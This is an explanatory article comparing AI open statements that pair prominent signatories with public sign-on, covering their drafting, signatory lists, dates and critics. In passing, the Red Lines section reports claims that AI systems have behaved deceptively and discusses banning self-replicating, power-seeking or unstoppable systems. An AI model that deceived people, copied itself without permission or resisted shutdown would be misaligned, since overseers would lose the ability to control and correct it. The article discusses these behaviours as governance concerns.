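# AI statements that combine prominent signatories with open public sign-on

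## What a hybrid statement is, and the three main examples

Since 2015, researchers, executives and campaigners have often argued their views on artificial intelligence through open statements, which are texts published on a website with a list of names beneath them. Some are letters to governments, some are lists of principles, and a few are a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, has published more than a dozen and collects them on a page titled *FLI Open Letters*. Organisers add names in different ways, and readers need to know how a name was added to judge what it means.

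In a closed list, the organisers decide who can sign. In August 2017 the founders and chief executives of about 100 AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, called on the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons, as Kumar (2017) reported in *FLI August, 2017 Newsletter*. They wrote "as companies building the technologies", so agreeing with the letter was not enough to join it, and FLI's index still lists only 110 signatories. A September 2026 call for AI to remain under human control was even stricter. More than 27 heads of state and government signed it, according to AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), and only another government can join them. Readers can look up every name on a closed list, but they cannot tell from it how many other people agree.

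An open petition, by contrast, relies on the number of signatures, and an expert's signature counts the same as anyone else's. The advocacy group Ekō runs one, *Say No To Reckless AI*, whose form has fields for email, full name and country. Anyone who confirms that they are 16 or older can sign. Ekō displays no prominent supporters next to the form. It wants one million signatures, which it describes as "a powerful public mandate" to put before lawmakers, regulators and technology executives.

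A hybrid statement displays prominent signatories its organisers have chosen and also collects signatures through a form. Headline signatories are the people the organisers invite or select to appear first, with name and title. Public signatories are those who sign through the form and are counted without the organisers selecting them. Sign-on is open if anyone may complete the form, and reviewed if the organisers publish an entry only when they judge the signer eligible.

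Two of the three main examples, the Asilomar AI Principles and the Statement on Superintelligence, have open sign-on. The third, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is a partial hybrid. It has prominent signatories and a sign-on form, but it is not open to the general public. Its organisers invite individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to complete the form, and they review each submission before publishing it. The Future of Life Institute also reviews signatures, but only to check that they are genuine, not that the signer is important. It describes using email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and a check by its vetting team.

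The preamble to FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives a reason for collecting both kinds of signature. The statement is meant to create common knowledge that more and more "experts and public figures" oppose racing towards superintelligence. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it, and a public list of names is a fairly direct way to create it. But that sentence of the preamble doesn't mention the general public, who presumably supplied nearly all of the tens of thousands of signatures that FLI displays above it. It is not obvious what the large number is evidence of, or whether it helps or dilutes the names. The central question about the design is whether separating experts from the public makes a statement more believable, and to whom.

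Answering this question means looking separately at the text, the prominent signatories, the rule on who may sign, the labels that mark some signatories as experts, the number of signatories, the effect on credibility, and how organisers later use the signatures.

Hybrid statements vary in who their headline signatories are and how many others sign. Headline signatories need not be experts. Team Human's 2026 pledge, *#TeamHuman*, opens with YouTube creators, listed above a form that anyone can fill in. The organisers say these creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Headline signatories can also be organisations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) leads with the logos of groups such as the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. An open form may attract few signatures. AI Safety Connect, which runs events on AI safety around UN meetings,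 issued a statement in September 2026 with two of the Red Lines organisers. Beside it was a link to a sign-on form, with no stated requirement about signatories' standing. Four days later, AI Safety Connect listed 22 organisations and nine people.

### The three cases

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that FLI held at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California from 5 to 8 January 2017, attended by more than 100 researchers and other leading figures, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The organisers had drafted the principles beforehand, and the participants discussed them there. Of the 23 principles, five concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern what FLI calls longer-term issues. They are norms more than demands, since they set no deadline and don't require any particular government to act. For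 example, teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and humans should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI systems. FLI published the principles with an "Add your name" form, which is open to anyone and is still on the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

Three organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it that morning at a UN meeting, according to the organisers' release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The organisers urge governments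 to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning AI uses or behaviours that governments would prohibit everywhere. They give examples, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system or building systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation. However, the campaign does not endorse any specific line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so signatories have backed only the idea of red lines and the deadline for agreeing on them. Only prominent people and organisations may sign.

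A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. FLI's position had shifted since 2017, when the last of the Asilomar principles treated superintelligence as something to develop for the benefit of all humanity. Anyone may sign the statement. That month, in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, FLI invited its newsletter's readers, more than 60,000 by its own count, to add their names and share the link.

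| | Asilomar AI Principles | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | 23 principles, about 570 words | Four short paragraphs, about 185 words | 30 words, plus a preamble |
| Headline list | A selection from the full list; signatories include Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking | Portraits with titles: Nobel laureates, former heads of state, AI scientists | AI scientists alongside politicians, business figures, faith leaders and entertainers |
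| Sign-on rule | Open | Reviewed: "significant standing or achievement" | Open |
| Labels | "AI/Robotics Researchers" and "Other Endorsers" | Each person's posts and prizes; organisations in a separate list | One total for all signers; FLI's publicity groups the well-known ones by background |
| Latest count | 5,720 (March 2026) | More than 300 people and more than 90 organisations (30 July 2026) | 134,015 on FLI's main site (17 June 2026); 71,390 on the statement's own site (July 2026) |

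The word counts of the first two texts are approximate and leave out headings and introductions. The whole demand in the Red Lines text is in its closing sentence of 26 words, and the rest is argument for it. The Red Lines and Superintelligence demands are therefore about equally long, and the texts differ mainly in how much reasoning a signer has to accept along with the demand. Someone who signs the Red Lines call also endorses the claim that some AI systems have already behaved deceptively. Someone who signs the Asilomar list endorses positions on judicial transparency, personal data and an arms race in weapons all at once.

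The shortest text in the table has by far the most signatures, but the comparison does not show that brevity attracts them. The two FLI statements came out more than eight years apart. By the time of the later one, the institute had a large mailing list, and the statement launched with both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among its signatories. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* covered the signatories as news. Ekō also collected 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures on the statement's own site through a parallel petition.

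The three counts also measure different things. The Red Lines figure of 300 covers only people and organisations that the organisers consider prominent, so it is not comparable with the Superintelligence statement's 134,015. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* splits its total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so the Asilomar statement is the only one of the three with a published number for specialists. The Future of Life Institute has two totals for the Superintelligence statement that differ by more than 60,000. The higher one, 134,015, may be out of date, because the institute was already displaying it in February 2026 and it had not changed by June.

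### Which dates to trust

Anyone who looks these statements up will run into wrong dates, mostly on FLI's own pages.

The Asilomar principles date from January 2017, although FLI's index of letters and the page that holds the text both give 11 August 2017. FLI posted its account of the drafting, *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), on 18 January. By 31 January more than 1,500 people had signed, according to *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, a report from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose director had attended. FLI presented the principles to its subscribers on 2 February in its *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The August date has since spread, for example to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's reprint of the text.

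The date error for the Superintelligence statement is smaller but more misleading. FLI's website lists the statement under 22 September 2025, but its newsletter gives the release date as 22 October. Castanet's report that the letter came out on a Wednesday supports the later date, because 22 October was a Wednesday and 22 September was a Monday. The Red Lines call launched on 22 September, so a reader who relied on FLI's listing would conclude that the two statements appeared on the same day. Since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Mary Robinson and Stephen Fry signed both, the reader might also mistake them for one coordinated push. They had different organisers and came out a month apart, although FLI's president, Max Tegmark, did sign the Red Lines call.

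FLI's launch release for the same statement has a third date, 27 March 2026. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) writes that FLI launched the initiative "today". But FLI had already been displaying six-figure totals for weeks, so the March date must be that of a later posting.

The most likely explanation is that FLI's dates often record when somebody moved or reposted a page, though FLI does not say so. FLI also dates its open letter on research priorities for AI 28 October 2015, yet says that a letter by economists dated 19 June 2015 was inspired by "our Puerto Rico AI conference and open letter", almost certainly the research priorities letter. The date of the Red Lines call is clearer, because the organisers' release carries the date of the announcement and AI Safety Connect, writing on 24 September 2026, placed the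 launch at the UN General Assembly a year earlier.

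## How the text is fixed before the public signs

The wording of a hybrid statement is final by the time it reaches the public. Visitors to the sign-on page can add their names but cannot edit the text or suggest changes. Only FLI's staff and the hundred or so conference guests had a say in the wording of the Asilomar principles. For the Red Lines call, only a core team at the organising groups and some early signatories whom the team consulted had a say. FLI's preamble to the Superintelligence statement does not name the drafters, and even well-known supporters seem to have been able only to sign or decline. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that both thezvi and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed although they would have written a different statement.

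A signature shows that somebody preferred signing the text to not signing it. Whether it shows more depends on how the drafters arrived at the wording, and the organisers of the three statements did this very differently.

### The Asilomar procedure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to find out whether people in AI had a shared vision for the technology. By its own account, its staff first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage them. They reduced this list to a set of principles by looking for overlaps and simplifying. Before the Asilomar conference, they surveyed attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles, and FLI brought a heavily revised list to the conference.

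There, small breakout groups went through the list. They wrote some new principles, improved others, and wrote competing versions of several. FLI then asked all the attendees how far they supported each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had several people there, says its researchers and advisers helped develop and agree the text.

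This is more than most organisers of open letters do. The final survey is informative because attendees could reject a principle, or reject one wording and accept another. FLI does not report how many principles fell short or the exact vote on those that passed, so it is hard to tell how demanding the threshold was in practice.

FLI applied its 90% threshold to each principle separately, so strong support for every principle does not imply strong support for the whole list. If exactly 90% of attendees had backed each of the 23 principles, and their views on each were independent, only about 9% (0.9 to the power of 23) would have backed all of them. The true share was almost certainly well above 9%, because the same few sceptics probably voted against several principles. But the threshold still allowed a list that nobody fully accepted. If a different tenth of attendees had rejected each of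 ten principles, all ten would have passed even though no attendee agreed with all of them. FLI does not report how many attendees accepted the complete list, though everyone who signed later had to accept all of it.

A 90% threshold also favours general wording, since any sharp claim is likely to lose the support of a tenth of a mixed audience. The text itself acknowledges disagreement. Principle 19, "Capability Caution", begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he generally agreed with the principles but that several of their main terms still needed defining. Principle 21 requires efforts against catastrophic risk to be "commensurate" with expected impact. Lin pointed out that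 people could measure expected impact by the probability of the harm, its size, or the product of the two, and that the product can mislead when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. He also thought "beneficial" in the first principle was unclear, because a policy that benefits most people often hurts some.

Lin signed anyway. He thought FLI had consolidated the principles that Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House had already published, instead of just adding another set, and he called the result "something like a meta-analysis". He also thought the task was unusually hard, and in a remark to Gizmodo that appears in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, he described it as setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity".

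Later signatures on a text approved in this way give some evidence of its reach. The conference was invitation-only, so the survey could not show whether anybody outside would accept the list, and the signatures show that several thousand people did. They don't show what share of outsiders would, because an outsider who disagreed had no way to register it. They also can't change the 90% figure, which covers only the attendees, or show which of the 23 principles a signer cares about. FLI invited comments on every principle through its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, a moderated forum, but presented this as discussion and not as another round of drafting.

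### Two limits of the 90%

Bill Hibbard, who had written on the ethics and safety of AI, was one of the outsiders who disagreed. He had been a guest at FLI's previous conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, but not at Asilomar. On 1 February 2017, two weeks after FLI published its account of the drafting, he explained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) why he would not sign.

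Hibbard complained that only two principles on the list deal with making AI systems transparent, and that both are narrow. Principle 7 is about finding out why a system caused harm, and principle 8 is about explaining decisions in court. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. If AI transforms life as profoundly as principle 20 says it could, he argued, many of its effects will be too subtle for people to notice unless they know what the systems are for and how they work. He also thought phrases such as "human values" were ambiguous, since people disagree about values. Without transparency, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to settle those ambiguities fairly. He answered the objection that openness would help malicious developers by arguing that even respectable companies hide bad conduct in secret software, as Volkswagen did with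 its emissions tests.

The year before, Hibbard had written an article with David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and Ben Goertzel, who chairs a conference series on artificial general intelligence, calling for this kind of transparency. Hibbard wrote that if FLI had invited any of the three, they could have argued for a strong transparency principle.

He is right about the procedure. A vote can only measure support for principles on the ballot, and an idea may never get there if its advocates are absent. FLI's preliminary reading of existing reports was a partial safeguard, since it could pick up the views of people who weren't invited. Even on the ballot, Hibbard's principle might still have failed. It would have needed 90% support in a room that included senior people from AI companies, who would have found a duty to disclose how every advanced system works much harder to accept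 than the two narrow principles.

Hibbard also wrote that signing "indicates acceptance of this omission". That seems too strict, because people often sign documents they think are incomplete, as Lin did. Still, the form gave Hibbard no way to accept the 23 principles and ask for a 24th, and readers could not tell from the signature total that he had considered the text and refused to sign.

Dan Weld, a professor of computer science at the University of Washington, signed with a reservation about the Capability Caution principle. He agreed with its literal meaning, because as a scientist he opposes any unjustified assumptions. But he told FLI that the principle "seems to be implicitly saying" that AI may very soon become superhumanly intelligent and that this is what to worry about. He considered that a distraction from nearer problems, and worried more about job losses and terrorists using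 AI to kill people.

The sentence concerns how capable AI might eventually become and leaves open when, so it does not imply what Weld took it to imply. His reading was still reasonable, since the principle is grouped with others about existential risk and superintelligence, and he signed despite it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed because he wanted to go further than the principle. He thought researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that, much as cryptographers plan for the worst case. This is itself quite a strong assumption about the upper limit.

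To its credit, FLI published both comments side by side. But Weld and Yampolskiy count the same in the list of signatories, and someone who sees only the list would think they agree on this point.

### Precision and breadth

Hibbard thought the Asilomar text left too much out, while Weld thought one sentence in it suggested too much. In a statement meant for many signatories, each specific commitment gives some people a reason to refuse, but each gap or loose phrase lets people sign with different things in mind. FLI and the Red Lines organisers handled this problem differently in 2025.

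The Red Lines text names specific dangers and a deadline but does not propose any particular red line. Its first paragraph lists risks that AI could escalate, including engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. The second says that developers are giving AI systems more autonomy although some systems have already behaved deceptively, and it cites experts who warn that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. In the third, signatories ask for "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and on AI companies' voluntary commitments. The last paragraph states the demand, including the deadline and a call for robust enforcement.

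The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives its examples, currently ten, in an FAQ below the text. Six would prohibit uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of humans. The other four concern what systems can do, and one of these would ban any system that its operators could not shut down immediately after losing control of it. The organisers add that their answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". The FAQ is the most concrete part of the campaign, but the signatories did not sign it and the organisers can change it. They have edited it since the launch, and it now mentions a report from March 2026, six months later.

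The organisers deliberately left specific red lines out of the text. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads CeSIA and was one of the lead organisers, defended the choice on the forum LessWrong against a critic, habryka, who insisted that the central question was what the lines are. Segerie replied that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". He said even the core team could not confidently agree on how to word the lines, and he thought some of the wordings would have done more harm than good. Habryka also predicted that the vagueness would cause confusion and conflict later. Segerie conceded that habryka might be right, since negotiating the actual lines could be painful.

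The organisers also chose their words to suit the people they hoped to recruit. In a comment on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the announcement on LessWrong, one reader was disappointed that the call didn't mention extinction. The organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word for a long time, but left it out because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead, partly because of feedback from early signatories. Prospective headline signatories therefore influenced the text in a way that people who later completed the form could not, in some cases only because the organisers guessed what they would refuse.

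Here the organisers publicly acknowledged the trade-off between precision and breadth, which is better evidence for it than any comparison of signature counts. But their account rests on their judgement of what politicians would accept, because they did not publish a version with "extinction" in it to see who signed.

Leaving the lines out of the Red Lines call has a drawback. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the call on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a red line only works if it is precise enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission is fairly easy to specify, because copying is an identifiable action. A ban on "power-seeking" is much harder, since a system that gathers more computing power to finish a harmless task might seem to be doing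 the same thing. The article suggests describing some behaviour that is clearly acceptable and some that clearly is not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Signing the call did not require anyone to take a position on these questions.

Smaller groups can commit to more. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, calls on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. A long list of former presidents and ministers would probably not agree on a number like that.

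The prohibition in FLI's Superintelligence statement, with its two conditions of scientific consensus and public buy-in, is a single red line in the Red Lines campaign's terms. When the critic pressed Segerie for a tougher example, he quoted a letter from the Vatican with almost the same wording as FLI's demand and first condition. Signers of FLI's statement therefore know what they want governments to ban, unlike signers of the Red Lines call. But the statement sets no deadline and does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

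Thezvi places the statement between two from 2023. In March of that year, FLI called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence that called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority but proposed no policy. The chief executives of leading AI companies signed it. Thezvi thinks the pause letter did lasting damage because opponents have used it ever since to suggest that anyone worried about AI must have wanted that pause. Thezvi is a partisan, but the complaint points to an easily missed drawback of making a precise demand, which is that critics can attribute it to people who never signed it.

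FLI's middle course attracted signatories whom CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They did not all sign for quite the same reason. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast episode on the statement, the host said in his introduction that he had signed because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, especially one in which AI systems improve themselves. His reason is close to the preamble, which opposes "a rush", but the statement goes further and demands a prohibition.

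### Would a workable ban be as easy to sign?

Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, attacked the statement as soon as it came out. Thezvi, who collected the exchange and disagrees with Ball, reports that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball argued that any version of the ban that governments could carry out "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone in the world from building superintelligence would require a global body with practically unchecked power. On this view, the statement is popular only because the drafters left that requirement out.

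Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the text a "Stop AI" letter. His support gave the objection little beyond political weight. FLI welcomes AI tools in its preamble, and, as thezvi points out, Krishnan did not expect even human-level AI soon. If he is right about that, a ban on superintelligence would stop very little for years.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements as a first step, in which people establish that many of them care about something before they work out specific plans. He doubted that a ban would have to take the form Ball assumed, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Ball granted that the campaign to abolish slavery was a fair analogy. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part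 because he could not see how existing research would continue under it.

This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He imagined that the drafters had added the conditions as a compromise, to make the statement more appealing to people like Ball, and said, "I guess they were wrong." Thezvi doubts that Ball would have stayed silent without the conditions. If Ball meant it, softening the demand to broaden its support gave him his objection. Kokotajlo called the statement basically common sense and admitted that it was not a detailed policy.

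Max Tegmark, FLI's president, compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, arguing that people rightly demanded a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of superintelligence. The comparison shows that a demand can be meaningful before anyone has written the law, but it is less useful as a guide to what happens next. Campaigners against child labour could point to children in factories, and people who argued over the right age limit still agreed on the obvious cases. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and people who disagree about what it would be like may not agree even on the obvious cases.

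Ball gave a concrete example of this when he debated Tegmark on Shapira's podcast Doom Debates (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He argued that a ban needs a law, and the law would have to define superintelligence. He expected that by about 2030 a system would have solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and be better than any person at coding and legal reasoning. He did not think this system would be inherently dangerous, but many plausible definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He also thought researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that work, and he feared this group would become a monopoly.

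The preamble's definition partly answers the question, because a system that excels only at mathematics, code and law would not outperform humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. But the demand itself does not include the definition, and regulators who wanted to prevent such a system would have to act before it existed.

Tegmark answered differently, saying that the law would not need to define superintelligence at all. He thought governments should treat AI as they treat medicines, and make companies show independent experts, before release, that their systems will not cause harms such as helping terrorists to build bioweapons or overthrowing the government. His example was thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Regulators now require trials that would reveal any serious side effect, rather than banning medicines that cause those particular defects. Ball replied that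 Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime "instead of" a ban. Tegmark did not object, and said that it was very much inspired by how governments handle other technologies.

Tegmark showed that a workable version need not involve a world body with unchecked power, so Ball had not shown that every version would be unattractive. Many people might happily sign a call for safety testing before release, but that would be a different text. A drug regulator does not wait for broad scientific consensus or ask for public buy-in, so Tegmark's version relaxes the statement's first condition and drops the second. It would also apply to powerful AI systems well short of superintelligence. Ball was therefore right that the signatures on the statement don't transfer to any law that results from it, but this is a weaker claim than that the statement is silly.

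Ball's weakest answer was to Alexander's question about doing nothing. He proposed instead to let courts deal with harms as they arise and to develop standards over a decade or more. He accepted that lawsuits are no help if everyone is dead, and that such extreme risks are a classic case for policy beyond liability. He was relying on those risks being unlikely, or at least on having time to see them coming. Someone who shares that view has good reason to insist on seeing the law before signing. But a person who fears superintelligence and expects it within a few years will see waiting for a finished law as the greater risk, and will think a sentence without the details is worth signing.

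## How the headline names are chosen and arranged

Organisers recruit their headline signatories privately before they publish the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) went online at 04:01 UTC on 22 October 2025, one minute past midnight on the US east coast. The timing suggests that FLI had given journalists the names under an embargo until midnight. Hundreds of public figures had already signed, and FLI's launch release includes comments from eleven of them. FLI had already settled the names at the top of the list before the public began signing through the form.

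FLI does not say whom it approached, so outsiders can see who accepted but know very little about who declined. They can examine how FLI presented those who accepted: the order of the names, the few words describing each person, and the comments.

### The first ten names

Soon after the launch, thezvi noted the ten names that appeared on the statement's page before the first break in the list. In order, they were Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Susan Rice, Mike Mullen and Joe Crowley.

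| What they bring | Names | Places on the page |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | 1 to 3 |
| Business | Wozniak (Apple), Branson (Virgin) | 4 and 5 |
| Politics and media of the right | Bannon, Beck | 6 and 7 |
| Democratic politics | Rice, Crowley | 8 and 10 |
| Military | Mullen | 9 |

Three of the ten are AI researchers. Wozniak is a computer engineer, but he counts here as a business figure because he made his name with Apple's early machines, not AI. Bannon was Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Beck is a conservative talk-radio host. Rice was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Crowley was a Democratic congressman from New York. Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama, so he is hard to assign to either party.

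The researchers are a minority, but they are listed first, so visitors see people who can judge the technology before anyone whose main contribution is political reach. The five political and military names are all American, which fits the campaign's goal of getting the US government to step in. None of the five held public office at the time.

FLI arranged the names differently for journalists. The summary at the top of its release, which Hardin wrote, also begins with Bengio and Hinton, but then lists Bannon and Beck, ahead of Rice and the two businessmen. Prince Harry and his wife Meghan are in neither the first ten nor this summary, but appear further down the release among other notable signatories.

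### Bannon and Rice on one list

The Associated Press (AP) described Bannon and Beck as surprises. Its story, which CBS News carried as *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*, said FLI included them to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement at a time when his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI development. The AP did not quote anybody at FLI saying this, so it may be the reporter's own reading of the list, though a plausible one. Max Tegmark told the AP that past arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now "gone very mainstream". The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance* also treats the list's breadth as a deliberate appeal to people outside AI research.

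Reuters read Bannon's signature differently, as a reflection of potentially growing concern about AI among the populist right, according to *Hundreds of scientists, politicians and celebrities call for a halt* (2025), a report by the Greek outlet Proto Thema that drew on the agency. The two accounts are compatible, since FLI may have sought Bannon out but he still had to agree. But neither he nor Beck immediately answered requests for comment, and neither has a comment in FLI's release, so the launch coverage gave little idea of why they signed.

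Johnnie Moore is better evidence of concern on the right, because he gave his reasons. He is an evangelical leader and was one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers. In the release, he calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* called him one of the most notable signatories and a sign of concern among the religious right. Transformer, which covers AI policy, disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.

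In its October newsletter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked, "who would've predicted Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signing the same open letter?" FLI argued that preventing harm from AI is one of the few issues on which left and right are coming together, and cited polling in which 70% of Republican voters called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. The polling supports that argument much better than the signatures do, because agreement between two famous people doesn't show what their parties' voters think. The pairing does make the statement harder to dismiss as one party's project.

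It is unclear whether Bannon and Beck reached the audience that the AP had in mind. Turning Point USA, a conservative student organisation where their influence might be expected to show, covered the statement. Its article listed Wozniak and Branson first, then Bengio and Hinton, and named Bannon and Beck only after Mullen and Rice. This is only one article, but its writer apparently did not think the conservative names should come first.

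### Titles and comments

The organisers give each headline signatory a short title and choose which part of the person's career it mentions. FLI's release calls Bannon and Beck "leading media voices", which is accurate but leaves out Bannon's time in the White House, while it identifies Rice as Obama's national security adviser. It calls Prince Harry and Meghan "digital safety advocates", which gives them a reason to be on the list other than fame.

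Prizes need the most care. The release lists Beatrice Fihn among its Nobel laureates, and she seems to be one of the five it advertises. Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when it won the 2017 Peace Prize, but the prize was not awarded to her personally. The Red Lines call had a similar case in Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons when it won in 2013. The call's page describes him as a recipient "on behalf of" the organisation. The difference is small, but journalists tend to copy phrases like "five Nobel laureates" without checking them.

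The comments let headline signatories say what they meant by signing, which public signatories cannot do, and their meanings differed. Bengio, in the release, describes what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence", as if it were worth reaching eventually. The actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it completely unnecessary. A ban with conditions for lifting it suits Bengio's view, while Fry and Harari seem to want something more permanent.

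Russell's comment bears on the dispute over whether the statement is a real ban. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The statement he signed, however, calls for a "prohibition". The two are consistent if a conditional prohibition amounts to a safety requirement, as in Tegmark's comparison with medicines, but Russell's comment makes the demand sound milder than the statement does.

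Only two of the eleven people quoted in the release, Bengio and Russell, are AI researchers. The release prints Prince Harry's comment twice, in slightly different versions. The longer one ends "There is no second chance", and the British broadcaster GB News built a story around that line, *Prince Harry warns 'no second chance' in new open letter* (Donaldson, 2025).

### Who was missing

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Harrison Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, listed the notable absentees as OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman, xAI's founder Elon Musk, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI.

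Some of them had signed earlier statements. Musk signed FLI's 2023 call for a pause, although he was founding xAI at about the same time. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction published in May 2023, lists Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei. FLI's 2025 page also lists Bengio and Hinton first, but Russell, Wozniak and Branson come next.

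The chief executives of the major US developers most likely did not sign the 2025 statement because of its text. The 2023 sentence proposed no policy, whereas the 2025 statement would prohibit something that several of the companies say they are trying to build. Tegmark told the AP that he had written to all of these chief executives but had not expected them to sign. He said he empathised with them because they felt an irresistible pressure to keep going and not be overtaken, but that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. A campaign with that aim does not need the companies' signatures and might look weaker with them.

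Still, the chief executives Tegmark wrote to had at least been asked to sign, which makes their absences more informative than most. Usually, someone whose name is missing from an open letter could have disagreed with it, never seen it, or seen it and done nothing.

Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the page for FLI's statement also included remarks by Altman, Amodei, Suleyman, Sacks and Musk, none of whom had signed. Euronews's *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown* (Davies, 2025) quoted two of them. Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Suleyman had said "we shouldn't be inventing it" until people can prove unequivocally that it is safe.

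Suleyman's remark comes close to the statement's first condition, so it is fair to ask why he did not sign. Altman's remark, from a 2015 blog post, is weaker evidence of agreement, because someone can believe that a technology is extremely dangerous and also that careful people should build it. Readers who skim the page could mistake the quotations for partial endorsements.

SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the launch list of signatories included two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of the month, FLI was also citing researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta as signatories.

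### Which names the press led with

FLI put its scientists first, but editors could lead with other names. Twenty-one English-language headlines from the launch coverage show which names they chose. Eight of the articles certainly appeared on 22 October. The others report the launch as news, though a few may have come out later.

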